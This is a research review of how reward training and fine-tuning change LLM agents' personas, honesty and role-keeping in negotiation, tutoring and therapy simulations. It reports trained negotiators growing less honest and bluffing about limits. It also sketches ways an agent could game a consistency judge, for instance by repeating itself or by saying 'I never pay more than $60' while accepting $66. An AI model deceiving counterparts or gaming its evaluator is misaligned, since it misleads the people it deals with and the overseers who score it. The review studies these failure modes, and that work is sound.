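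Chawla and colleagues use "personality" to mean the consistent behaviour of a trained agent. Their networks had no system prompt, so there was no assigned persona for training to weaken. Their study shows that a reward can produce a personality, but it did not test what happens when the reward favours one personality and the prompt describes another.

### Harder bargains and less honesty

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, three researchers at the University of Edinburgh trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, with personas in its prompts. In every round, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent a message and a price. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. The agent's reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. The researchers ran each negotiation 16 times and ranked the attempts to decide which to reinforce. They set β,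 the penalty for moving away from the original model, to just 0.001.

They trained a buyer against a fixed seller, then a seller against a fixed buyer, and finally one model playing both sides. When they trained only one side, the trained agent knew its partner's reservation price, but the partner knew only a range for the trained agent's.

GPT-5.2 then rated honesty from 0 to 4. An outright lie about the reservation price scored 0, a misleading claim 1, and silence without deception 2. Openness scored higher, even when it put the agent at a disadvantage. A similar scale for credulity ran from complete distrust to complete trust. GPT-5.2 was given both sides' true reservation prices, so it could recognise false claims about them.

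Honesty was low before any training. In the researchers' tests of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents that knew the other side's limit averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Training Qwen3-8B lowered its honesty further. The researchers used two update rules, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they limit the size of each update:

| Agent trained | Update rule | Change in price | Change in agent's earnings | Change in agent's honesty |
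|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

Prices and earnings are shares of the surplus, so a price change of −0.45 would save the buyer $9 in the bicycle example, where the surplus is $20. The CISPO seller got the highest prices and became the least honest, but it gained less than the GRPO seller because it lost more deals. Its deal rate fell by about 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the GRPO seller.

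The CISPO seller's completed deals had an average price slightly above the buyer's limit. A deal requires the buyer to bid at least the final price, so many of these buyers must have bid above their own limit. The buyer had no training in this experiment, so training one agent on reward can make its partner fail in its role even when the partner's weights and instructions are unchanged.

The fall in honesty is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the judge saw the offers as well as the messages. In two published negotiations over a bag of salt, one from before the self-play training and one from after, the sellers' messages are nearly the same. The untrained seller mentions a "fair price", asks for $5.50 and gets 2 out of 4 for honesty. The trained seller wants "a fair price that benefits both parties", asks for $7.00, which is above the buyer's limit of $6.17, and gets 0. The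 lower score is reasonable because calling $7.00 fair is more misleading. But any seller that raised its price and kept its usual phrases could lose points in the same way, so the honesty score partly double-counts harder bargaining.

Some of the movement in the ratings must come from how the conversation went rather than from a change in the agent, because the ratings of untrained partners moved too. The fixed buyer's credulity rating rose by 0.46 when it faced the GRPO seller. In negotiations where neither side knew the other's limit, training the buyer with CISPO lowered its own honesty rating by 0.20 and the untrained seller's by 0.12. Counting false statements about limits would give a cleaner result.

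### Which part of the identity changed?

The agents mostly kept their assigned roles after training. The model trained to play both sides used the same weights for both roles, but it pushed the price down when its prompt made it a buyer and up when its prompt made it a seller.

Loyalty didn't always make the agents effective. The trained sellers earned more only when they knew the buyer's limit, as in training, or when both sides knew everything. When neither side knew the other's limit, the GRPO seller's share of the surplus was 0.10 lower than before training, and the CISPO seller's was 0.28 lower. In the salt negotiation, where the trained model played both sides, the buyer paid $6.50, 33 cents above its limit. These agents seem to have learned to make aggressive offers and to have made them even where they no longer helped.

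It is harder to judge whether the agents stayed in character. In the one scenario printed in full, the seller's persona is a market vendor who aims for "competitive pricing with supermarkets while making a modest profit". A buyer's limit in this study is the price at which it can buy the item elsewhere, so a seller that takes the whole surplus or more is neither pricing competitively nor making a modest profit. If the personas in training were similar, reward probably pulled the sellers out of character. But the researchers never scored how well the agents matched these descriptions or ran the trained model without them, so we can't tell how much the personas influenced the agents at all.

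The most likely change is to the model's default character as a bargainer. Prices rose in all four information conditions after seller training and fell in all four after buyer training, which suggests a general habit. The prompts didn't tell the model to be honest, so its drop in honesty didn't violate an assigned value, unlike the dishonest product listings described earlier. Its messages stayed bland and polite while its offers became extreme, so a judge who rated only tone would probably report that the persona was intact.

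### A buyer that keeps to its budget

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with a more detailed score. Verifiable rewards are scores that a program can calculate exactly, without a judge. If the buyer reaches a deal, its reward is:

*reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|, limited to between −1 and 1*

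Ending without a deal earns 0, but an offer above the budget or a badly formatted reply ends the negotiation and earns −1. When the seller's cost is higher than the buyer's budget, any deal would give a negative reward, so walking away is the best result. This reward avoids the flaw in Bergemann and colleagues' training score, which did not distinguish a refusal from a losing deal.

The buyer was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and an untrained copy played the seller. They haggled over 802 Amazon products, for up to six rounds per negotiation. Training ran for 60 updates of 512 negotiations each, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. On 128 other products, the trained buyer reached a deal 92 per cent of the time and took 84 per cent of the surplus in those deals, up from 73 and 24 per cent before training. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort reached deals as often as the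 trained buyer but took only 44 per cent of the surplus.

During the first 12 training updates, the buyer learned to open with very low offers. Sellers then refused so often that the deal rate collapsed. From about the 20th update, the buyer raised its opening offers a little. After the 30th, it lowered them again while still closing about 90 per cent of deals. Liu and colleagues attribute this last stage to more sophisticated persuasion.

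Their published example suggests that the trained buyer got a lower price largely through its offers. For a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70, the buyer had a budget of $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and paid $56. The trained buyer opened at $10, and the seller immediately replied that it couldn't go below $30. Two messages later, they agreed on $30. The trained buyer had said little except that it was short of money, so its low opening offer explains the price better than its wording does. Replaying the same offers with neutral messages would show how much the wording contributes.

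The example also shows a change in honesty that Liu and colleagues don't discuss. The untrained buyer called $56 its "max budget", which was true. The trained buyer said of $30, "I can go no higher", although its budget was also $56. Such bluffs are normal in haggling, and two transcripts can't establish a trend. But the reward has no term for honesty, so nothing in training discouraged bluffing.

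By contrast, the reward does take offers above the budget into account, and these fell from 10.35 to 0.10 per cent of negotiations. Training on reward can strengthen a part of the role that the score includes while weakening something that it leaves out.

### Did the unyielding sellers give in?

Liu and colleagues gave some test sellers a difficult persona. One version told the seller to be "OVERLY STUBBORN and UNYIELDING", to refuse almost every offer, and not to budge until it got the maximum for itself. The trained buyer had never practised against such a seller, although it had practised against the same underlying model:

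| Buyer | Deals with default seller | Deals with unyielding seller | Buyer exceeded budget with unyielding seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen | 91.99% | 40.04% | 1.17% |
| Untrained Qwen | 73.44% | 0.78% | 36.72% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 91.80% | 6.64% | 0.00% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 91.21% | 8.01% | 4.88% |

With the stubborn persona, more than a third of the untrained buyer's negotiations ended because it offered more than its budget. The trained buyer almost never did this and still closed six times as many deals as GPT-5.4.

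The trained buyer may have persuaded the sellers to break character. If an unyielding seller refuses GPT-5.4 more than 90 per cent of the time but sells to another buyer 40 per cent of the time, its stubbornness looks fragile. The instruction not to budge supports this view. In the cologne example, the list price exceeded the buyer's whole budget, so a seller who took "the maximum" to mean the list price could not have sold to that buyer without breaking character.

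However, the persona instruction was to refuse *almost* every offer, so a seller can refuse five offers and accept the sixth without breaking it. The seller also had instructions to reach a deal at the highest price it could get.

The prices suggest that much of the persona survived. Liu and colleagues report that the trained buyer took 0.133 of the surplus from unyielding sellers, and they define this as an average over completed deals. The definition doesn't fit their other figures. If it were right, the average reward over all negotiations would be at most about 0.05 (0.40 × 0.133), but they report 0.117. The numbers do fit if failed negotiations count as zero. In that case, the buyer's share in completed deals was about a third:

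*0.133 / 0.400 ≈ 0.33*

The unyielding sellers therefore kept about two thirds of the surplus when they sold, while default sellers kept 16 per cent against the same buyer. For the cologne, that would mean a price of about $45 rather than about $29. The unyielding sellers also turned down a deal in most negotiations. A seller that had reverted to its default would have made a deal in about 92 per cent of negotiations, at much lower prices.

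Some sellers may still have given in completely while others never moved, which would produce similar averages. Liu and colleagues publish no transcripts with unyielding sellers. It would help to know how many offers each seller refused, whether it lowered its own price, whether the offer it accepted was better than those it had refused, and when each buyer gave up. If GPT-5.4 tended to quit after two refusals and the trained buyer kept bidding for all six rounds, some of the gap between 6.64 and 40.04 per cent would reflect how long the buyers kept bidding rather than how readily the sellers gave in.

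Liu and colleagues also report two different figures for the trained buyer's lead over GPT-5.4, a closed model. The trained buyer's share of the surplus from these sellers is eight times GPT-5.4's in the summary table, but about four times in the detailed results. Only the buyer was trained on reward, and it had no assigned temperament. The results for the unyielding sellers therefore show how an assigned character holds up against a stronger opponent, but not how it holds up in an agent that is learning from rewards.

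### Stable scores and faithful characters

The most direct evidence on how reward training affects persona expression comes from mathematics. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, study models that learn from verifiable rewards, in their case a point for every correct answer. They ask how much a persona in the prompt, such as a mathematician or a kindergartener, changes the results. Their persona stability score is:

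*stability = accuracy with the worst persona / accuracy with the best persona*

A score of 1 means that the persona makes no difference to accuracy. This is useful to someone who wants correct answers, but it doesn't measure persona fidelity. A model that ignored its persona entirely would get a perfect score, even though a model faithfully playing a kindergartener should fail at competition mathematics.

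Oh and colleagues first compared existing Qwen3 models, which come from a training process that uses verifiable rewards, with Llama models, which do not. The Qwen3 models' accuracy varied less across personas. A judge also compared how childlike two models sounded when solving problems as a kindergartener. Leaving out ties, it chose Llama 3.1 8B as more childlike than the much larger Qwen3-32B about 60 per cent of the time. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the reward was responsible.

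To explain the pattern, Oh and colleagues treat training as a filter on styles of answering. In their simplified model, training changes how common each style is as follows:

*new share of a style ∝ old share × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × chance that the style leads to a correct answer]*

Suppose a childlike style and a textbook style are equally common at first, and e^(1/β) = 10. If the childlike style gives correct answers 40 per cent of the time and the textbook style 80 per cent, their weights are 4.6 and 8.2, and the childlike style's share falls from 50 to 36 per cent. If both styles were right 80 per cent of the time, their shares would stay equal, because in this model a style becomes less common only if it reduces accuracy.

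Their remedy, PerMix-RLVR, attaches a random persona to each training problem and still rewards only correct answers. The idea is that the model learns to reason well in many voices instead of just its usual one. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, they trained several versions on school-level problems. They tested accuracy on harder ones, using new personas, and measured fidelity with the part of PersonaGym that asks an agent directly about its persona's attributes:

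| Training | Stability | Average accuracy | Persona consistency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.619 | 42.5% | 3.19 |
| Imitating worked answers | 0.805 | 34.6% | 2.53 |
| Imitating the same answers, with personas in the prompt | 0.880 | 34.2% | 2.88 |
| Imitating answers rewritten in the persona's voice | 0.591 | 37.4% | 3.31 |
| Verifiable rewards | 0.675 | 46.8% | 3.06 |
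| Verifiable rewards with random personas (PerMix-RLVR) | 0.818 | 47.1% | 3.41 |

The third row shows why stability and fidelity need to be measured separately. That model had the most stable accuracy, but it was worse at mathematics than the original and less consistent with its personas. Its accuracy was stable partly because it had become similarly mediocre under every persona.

Ordinary reward training lowered persona consistency by only 0.13 points. Oh and colleagues give no margin of error for this score, so the loss may be small or even due to chance. Training on plain worked answers to imitate lowered it by 0.66 points, so training on a narrow task in a neutral voice seems to be enough to harm a persona, even without reward. PerMix-RLVR did best on both accuracy and consistency, though in only one model.

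The method may not transfer to bargaining, where similar results across personas can mean that the persona has disappeared. A pirate and a professor can both solve an equation, so a model rewarded for correct answers doesn't have to choose between its persona and the reward, and similar results can be a sign of skill. A generous seller, however, has to give up money to be generous. Suppose a default seller earns $25 on a bicycle and a generous one earns $10, for an equivalent stability score of 0.40. If training raised the generous seller's earnings to $24, the score would improve to 0.96, but the generosity would be almost gone.

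The Edinburgh experiment already put different personas in its training prompts, much as PerMix-RLVR does, and its agents still became more extreme. That result is consistent with this worry, although nobody compared these agents with ones trained without personas. Including fidelity in the reward is another option, but it has its own drawbacks.

Researchers can use social simulations to look for the same trade-off in agents that have goals. Sotopia, the simulator that Cohen and colleagues used, scores goal achievement and believability separately, so they can train an agent on the goal score alone and check whether its believability falls.

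### Losing the habit of refusing

Training can also weaken a role when no reward is involved. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026), a fundraiser agent had up to ten messages to persuade another agent to donate money. The second agent had $100 from a lottery, and its prompt allowed it to donate if that seemed reasonable but told it to prioritise keeping as much as possible. Fifteen agents played both parts, in 1,049 games total.

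Two of the fifteen were models that the researchers had fine-tuned on 8,000 persuasive conversations. The assistant was always the persuader in these conversations and almost never had to refuse anything. This was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so no score rewarded it for winning. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, also played in its original form:

| Qwen3-8B holding the money | Original | After persuasion training |
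|---|---|---|
| Share of the $100 given away | 12.4% | 83.5% |
| Chance of giving something in its first reply | 14% | 71% |
| Average amount given in its first reply | $4.71 | $29.78 |

The instruction to keep the money and the opponents were the same in both cases. The agent abandoned its role mostly at the start, before the fundraiser had much chance to persuade it. This pattern differs from drift, and a test designed only to detect gradual change would misdescribe it.

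Persuasion training removed most of Qwen3-8B's ability to refuse, but it doesn't seem to have made the model much more persuasive. As a fundraiser, the model took an average of 9.1 per cent of the money before training and 19.8 per cent after. But technical failures ended 35 of the original model's 70 fundraising games before they had properly begun, and these counted as zero. In the other 35, the original model must have averaged about 18 per cent.

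The corpus is the most plausible cause, but the comparison isn't perfect. The original model ran through a commercial service, while the fine-tuned one was a compressed version on a local machine. The researchers had also added short empathetic openings to many of the training messages, which may have encouraged the model to be soft. They didn't train a comparison model on persuasive conversations that included refusals, so they couldn't test whether the missing refusals caused the collapse.

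They did try the reverse, by training a smaller Qwen model to imitate 842 replies from two Grok models that had given away almost nothing. The share the Qwen model gave away fell from 94.8 to 1.0 per cent, and it kept the full $100 in 98 per cent of games. Apparently, a modest amount of training can add or remove a model's tendency to refuse.

The new model had learned only from refusals, so that result has two possible explanations. The model may be following its instruction to keep the money more closely, or it may refuse everyone, whatever its prompt says. Giving it a generous persona would distinguish the two. If it still kept the whole $100, the training would have replaced one fixed habit with another.

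## What helps an agent stay in role, and at what cost?

Besides writing a good prompt, a developer can reward an agent for staying in character during training, strengthen the persona's influence while the agent writes, or check each message before it is sent. Researchers have tested all three, but in therapy sessions, role-play and office teams, where agents gained nothing by leaving their personas. Whether these methods would work in a negotiation is still partly guesswork.

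### Rewarding lines that fit the persona

Abdulhai and colleagues used prompt-to-line consistency, the share of an agent's lines that fit its persona, as a training reward. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored each line between 0 and 1 on how well it fit the persona, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring lines more likely.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B separately for three settings. In open-ended conversation, the agent played someone with a detailed life story who was getting to know a stranger. In education, it played a student who had to keep to one of 27 learning styles, such as learning through stories, no matter how the teacher taught. In therapy, it played a patient with a condition such as social anxiety. Models without this training tend to play patients who recover after a few kind words.

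The student setting was a response to a problem with reward in earlier work. Teacher models could easily persuade a student to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach, so they scored well without adapting to the student's original style. A negotiator trained to maximize profit could similarly persuade a partner with a weak persona to act in a way that is easier to profit from.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared their method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with the original model and two other kinds of training. One was supervised fine-tuning on dialogues written by three models. The other, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from a fixed set of lines labelled desirable or undesirable. The table shows prompt-to-line consistency after training:

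| Training | Open-ended conversation | Student | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.619 | 0.824 | 0.657 |
| Imitation | 0.980 | 0.826 | 0.561 |
| KTO | 0.968 | 0.585 | 0.339 |
| PPO | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.904 |

PPO started from the model already trained by imitation, so in open-ended conversation the reward added only 0.001. The evidence for rewarding consistency comes from the other two settings, especially therapy, where imitation made the patient less consistent and PPO then raised consistency far above its original level.

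After PPO, the student scored 0.990 for consistency in dialogues of both 10 and 60 lines, but the patient's score fell from 0.953 to 0.877. The paper's description of consistency after PPO as stable or improving in longer dialogues therefore fits the student but not the patient. Training probably slowed the patient's drift without stopping it, since the untrained model's score fell further, from 0.738 to 0.571. Each figure seems to come from only about ten conversations, so the patient's decline could be partly chance, but the score dropped at every length tested.

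The experiment rewarded these agents only for consistency, so it doesn't show whether they would keep their trained personas when rewarded for something else. PerMix-RLVR used another reward, but that reward didn't conflict with the personas.

### Strengthening the persona as the agent writes

Persona Dynamic Decoding changes how a model selects words without changing its weights. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation*, assume that only some of a persona's attributes matter at any moment. If a bicycle seller is generous and used to be a mechanic, the experience as a mechanic matters when the buyer asks about the brakes, and the generosity matters when the buyer asks for a discount.

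To find out which attributes matter, the method has the model draft a reply with the full persona in its prompt. It then removes one attribute at a time and calculates how likely the same draft would have been:

*importance = log (probability of the draft with the full persona / probability without the attribute)*

Suppose the seller's draft offers the bicycle for $60. The draft's probability is 0.20 with the full persona, 0.05 without "generous" and 0.18 without "former mechanic". The importance of generosity is then ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39, and the importance of the mechanic's background is ln(0.20/0.18) = 0.11.

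The model then writes the reply it will send. For each possible next token (a word or part of one), the method compares the model's predictions with and without each of the two most important attributes. This gives every attribute i a reward rᵢ, which is positive if the attribute makes the token more likely. With Iᵢ as the attribute's importance, the method combines the rewards and adjusts the probabilities:

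*R = Σᵢ Iᵢrᵢ / √(Σᵢ rᵢ²)*

*new probability ∝ old probability × e^(R/β)*

β controls how far the model can move from its original behaviour, as it does in reward training. If a token has an R of 0.7, a β of 1 roughly doubles its weight and a β of 0.5 roughly quadruples it. Very small values of β push the model so far from its normal predictions that it follows the persona less well.

The new method did modestly better than putting the persona in the prompt alone. With Qwen2.5-7B, on dialogues with characters from Chinese novels and scripts, GPT-4o rated the new method's replies better in 48.7 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary replies better in 38.5 per cent. On questions about the Big Five traits, the average score for expressing the assigned trait rose from 4.53 to 4.57 out of 5 for Qwen and from 4.47 to 4.57 for Llama 3 8B. For neuroticism, which is far from how an assistant normally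 sounds, Llama did slightly worse with the method than without it.

None of these tests involved bargaining or a payoff, and there is reason to doubt that the method would keep an agent in role if they did, because it estimates each persona attribute's importance from the model's own draft. If a stubborn buyer is told to maximise profit, its draft may accept the $66 offer. That draft would be more likely without the word "stubborn", so the method would give stubbornness negative importance and probably strengthen other attributes instead. It can amplify a persona that already affects the reply, but may do little for one that the payoff has overridden.

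Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested the method with deliberately poor drafts, and on average 3.7 of the top five attributes stayed the same. But they made the drafts worse through random sampling. Unlike a payoff, random sampling isn't likely to work against any particular attribute.

The method also takes more computing time. With two attributes, the model makes three predictions for every token instead of one. The developer needs access to the model's probabilities, so the method won't work with services that return only text.

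### Checking messages from outside

Agent Trajectory Control needs no such access, because it works on finished messages. In *ATC*, Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026) built it for teams of agents with separate jobs, such as planning, retrieving evidence and verifying results. Each role has a contract that lists what the agent must and must not do. A controller scores every proposed message against the contract and has a language model rewrite it before the other agents see it.

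The controller first turns the message into a vector, a list of numbers representing what the message does. Each role occupies its own region of the space of possible vectors, which the researchers build from a description of the role and examples of it. The drift score has four terms:

*drift = 1.00 × deviation + 1.00 × leakage + 0.50 × speech acts + 0.75 × breaches*

| Term | What it measures | Average, stable turns | Average, drifted turns |
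|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Squared distance from the agent's own role | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Leakage | Squared size of the part that falls within other roles | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Speech acts | A classifier's total confidence that the message does things the role may not do, such as giving orders | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Breaches | Prohibited behaviours present plus required ones missing | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| **Drift score** | Weighted sum | **0.36** | **1.47** |

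The averages come from a pilot sample, and scores in the main experiments were lower, so these numbers are more useful as an illustration of the formula than as thresholds.

To track an agent over time, Maliha and colleagues add up its scores and discount older turns by a factor of 0.95 per turn. If Eₜ is the score at turn t, the total after T turns is:

*cumulative drift = Σₜ 0.95^(T − t) × Eₜ*

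For an agent that is stable in its first turn and drifts in its second, this gives:

*0.95 × 0.36 + 1.47 = 1.81*

If the agent drifts first and then recovers, the total is 0.95 × 1.47 + 0.36 = 1.76. The order makes little difference because the discount is small. In a ten-round negotiation, the first round's score would still count for 63 per cent of its original value at the end.

The published algorithm adds up the drift scores *after* correction. If rewriting lowers the second message's score to 0.36, the cumulative drift is only 0.70, however high the original message scored. This total accurately reflects what the other agents saw, but anyone studying persistence would also need the original messages' scores, which the researchers' software records.

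In the hardest setting, a team of 12 agents from at least five model families handled business tasks. An automated judge found 93.5 per cent of turns consistent with the agent's role when the team used the controller, compared with 67.4 per cent with prompts alone and 78.2 per cent with a fixed workflow, the best alternative. The controller also raised the share of tasks completed from 59.2 per cent with prompts alone to 76.4 per cent. Adding a role label to every message, which resembles the declared roles that reduced echoing, raised consistency only to 72.6 per cent. With the controller, agents generated about 14 per cent more text and took a third longer than with prompts alone.

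These agents were colleagues with a common task, so the results may not carry over to a buyer and a seller. A planner and a verifier do different things, but both sides of a negotiation make offers, ask questions and refuse. The buyer's and seller's regions would therefore overlap heavily, and penalising leakage could discourage a normal counter-offer. The contract seems easier to transfer. For example, it could forbid a hotel customer from confirming bookings on the hotel's behalf.

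When reward conflicts with a persona, an external check has the advantage of not depending on what the agent has learned to prefer. A developer can enforce a spending limit without vectors, using a few lines of code to block any offer or acceptance above $60. The published version of Agent Trajectory Control scores a message again after rewriting it but releases it whatever the new score is, so enforcing a strict limit would require a rule that can stop the message.

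### What is staying in character worth?

None of the bargaining rewards described earlier includes a term for keeping an assigned persona. The same is true of the seller's reward in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026). The seller earns its own gain if a deal closes and a fixed penalty if none does, minus small penalties for badly formed messages and for dragging out the negotiation. A developer could combine a deal payoff with fidelity:

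*reward = deal payoff + w × fidelity*

The weight w is the amount of money that perfect fidelity is worth. Take the bicycle buyer whose true limit is $70 but whose persona rules out paying more than $60. The seller's last offer is $66, and fidelity is 1 if the buyer keeps to the persona and 0 if it doesn't:

| Buyer's choice | Deal payoff | Fidelity | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept $66 | $4 | 0 | 4 |
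| Refuse | $0 | 1 | w |

At a weight of 4, the two choices earn the same. Above 4, the $4 gain no longer justifies leaving character. With a weight between 4 and 5, the buyer would still break its persona at $65, where it would gain $5. A weight of 10 would be enough to keep the buyer within its $60 limit at every price, since it gains less than $10 at any price above $60.

In general, the weight has to be larger than:

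*money gained by leaving character / fidelity lost by leaving character*

How the developer measures fidelity therefore matters a lot. Suppose fidelity is the share of lines that fit the persona, as in Abdulhai and colleagues' reward, and the buyer writes nine stubborn lines before accepting in the tenth. Leaving character lowers its fidelity only from 1 to 0.9, so the weight has to exceed 4 / 0.1, or 40, to keep it in character. But at that weight each line counts as much as $4 of profit, so the agent would give up that much to reword one harmless line that the judge disliked.

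Judging errors raise the necessary weight too. If a judge catches 80 per cent of breaches and wrongly reports 10 per cent of faithful refusals, the buyer's expected fidelity is 0.2 when it accepts and 0.9 when it refuses. Because the difference is only 0.7, the weight has to exceed 4 / 0.7, or about 5.7. A penalty for failing to reach a deal also raises the necessary weight. With a $2 penalty, refusing would leave the buyer $6 worse off than accepting, so the weight would have to exceed 6 even with a perfect judge.

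### Lost deals and rigid characters

A weight high enough to protect a persona will also make the agent refuse profitable deals. The loss depends on the opponent, and one can estimate it from the Amazon haggling experiment by Liu, Chen and colleagues. With GPT-5.4 as the buyer, sellers with no assigned temperament took an average of about half the available surplus across all negotiations. Unyielding sellers closed so few deals with GPT-5.4 that they would have averaged at most about 7 per cent even if they had kept the whole surplus in every sale.

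Against the buyer trained by reinforcement learning, the same stubbornness helped the seller. Averaged over all negotiations, unyielding sellers kept about 27 per cent of the surplus and default sellers about 15 per cent, because higher prices more than made up for the lost sales. A fixed weight on fidelity would treat this case the same as the other, in which staying in character was disastrous for the seller.

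Keeping an agent in role can also do harm if the role is badly described. If the buyer's $60 ceiling was a bargaining tactic and not a real limit, better training or monitoring would make the $4 loss more certain. Maliha and colleagues warn that a poorly specified contract can make their controller miss drift or suppress useful behaviour. They checked 100 turns in which two roles legitimately overlapped. At the normal setting, the controller made harmful corrections in 5.6 per cent of cases. When they quadrupled the penalty for leakage, that rose to 18.4 per cent, and the share of useful content kept after rewriting fell from 94.3 to 82.1 per cent.

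The consistency reward could make a negotiator rigid in a different way. The judge in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment scores each line without the surrounding conversation, so it couldn't distinguish a stubborn seller's early concession from one made just before the deadline. Training on its scores would discourage both.

The trained patients may already show some rigidity. GPT-4o-mini scored ten of the therapy conversations at 85 per cent for clarity but 40 per cent for adaptivity. The paper gives no such scores for the untrained model, so the training may not be to blame. A separate test of general instruction-following found almost no change after training.

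### Learning to please the judge

An agent trained on a judge's scores learns what the judge rewards, including its mistakes. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' published dialogues, a student who likes to connect history, art and science asks how Zeus's role in Homer relates to fate in Greek tragedy. The judge's explanation is that this fits the student's learning style, but its verdict is "YES", which in that prompt means the line *contradicts* the persona. The judge makes the same mistake on two more of the student's five lines, so the dialogue scores 0.4, although the judge's explanations support a perfect score.

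Random errors like these mostly make training slower. Errors that an agent can exploit are more serious, and an agent can get a perfect score by repeating itself. In another example, a social-work student called Anaís gets full marks for five lines that nearly all repeat her passion for connecting people through food. These sample dialogues illustrate the scoring and aren't evidence that the trained agents learned to repeat themselves. But a reward that counts consistent lines gives an agent little reason to say anything new, since every new detail could contradict the persona.

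Abdulhai and colleagues also measured success with the same score they had used as the reward, so some of the improvement could come from the agent learning what the judge scores highly. They report that human ratings support the gains, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but they don't give separate human scores for the original and trained models.

In a negotiation, an agent could earn both parts of a combined reward without staying in role. The buyer could write "I never pay more than $60" in every message and then accept $66 through the separate command that closes the deal. This would satisfy a judge who reads only the messages and still earn the buyer the $4. To prevent this, the fidelity term has to include the agent's offers and acceptances, and a different judge, or people, should assess the agent after training.
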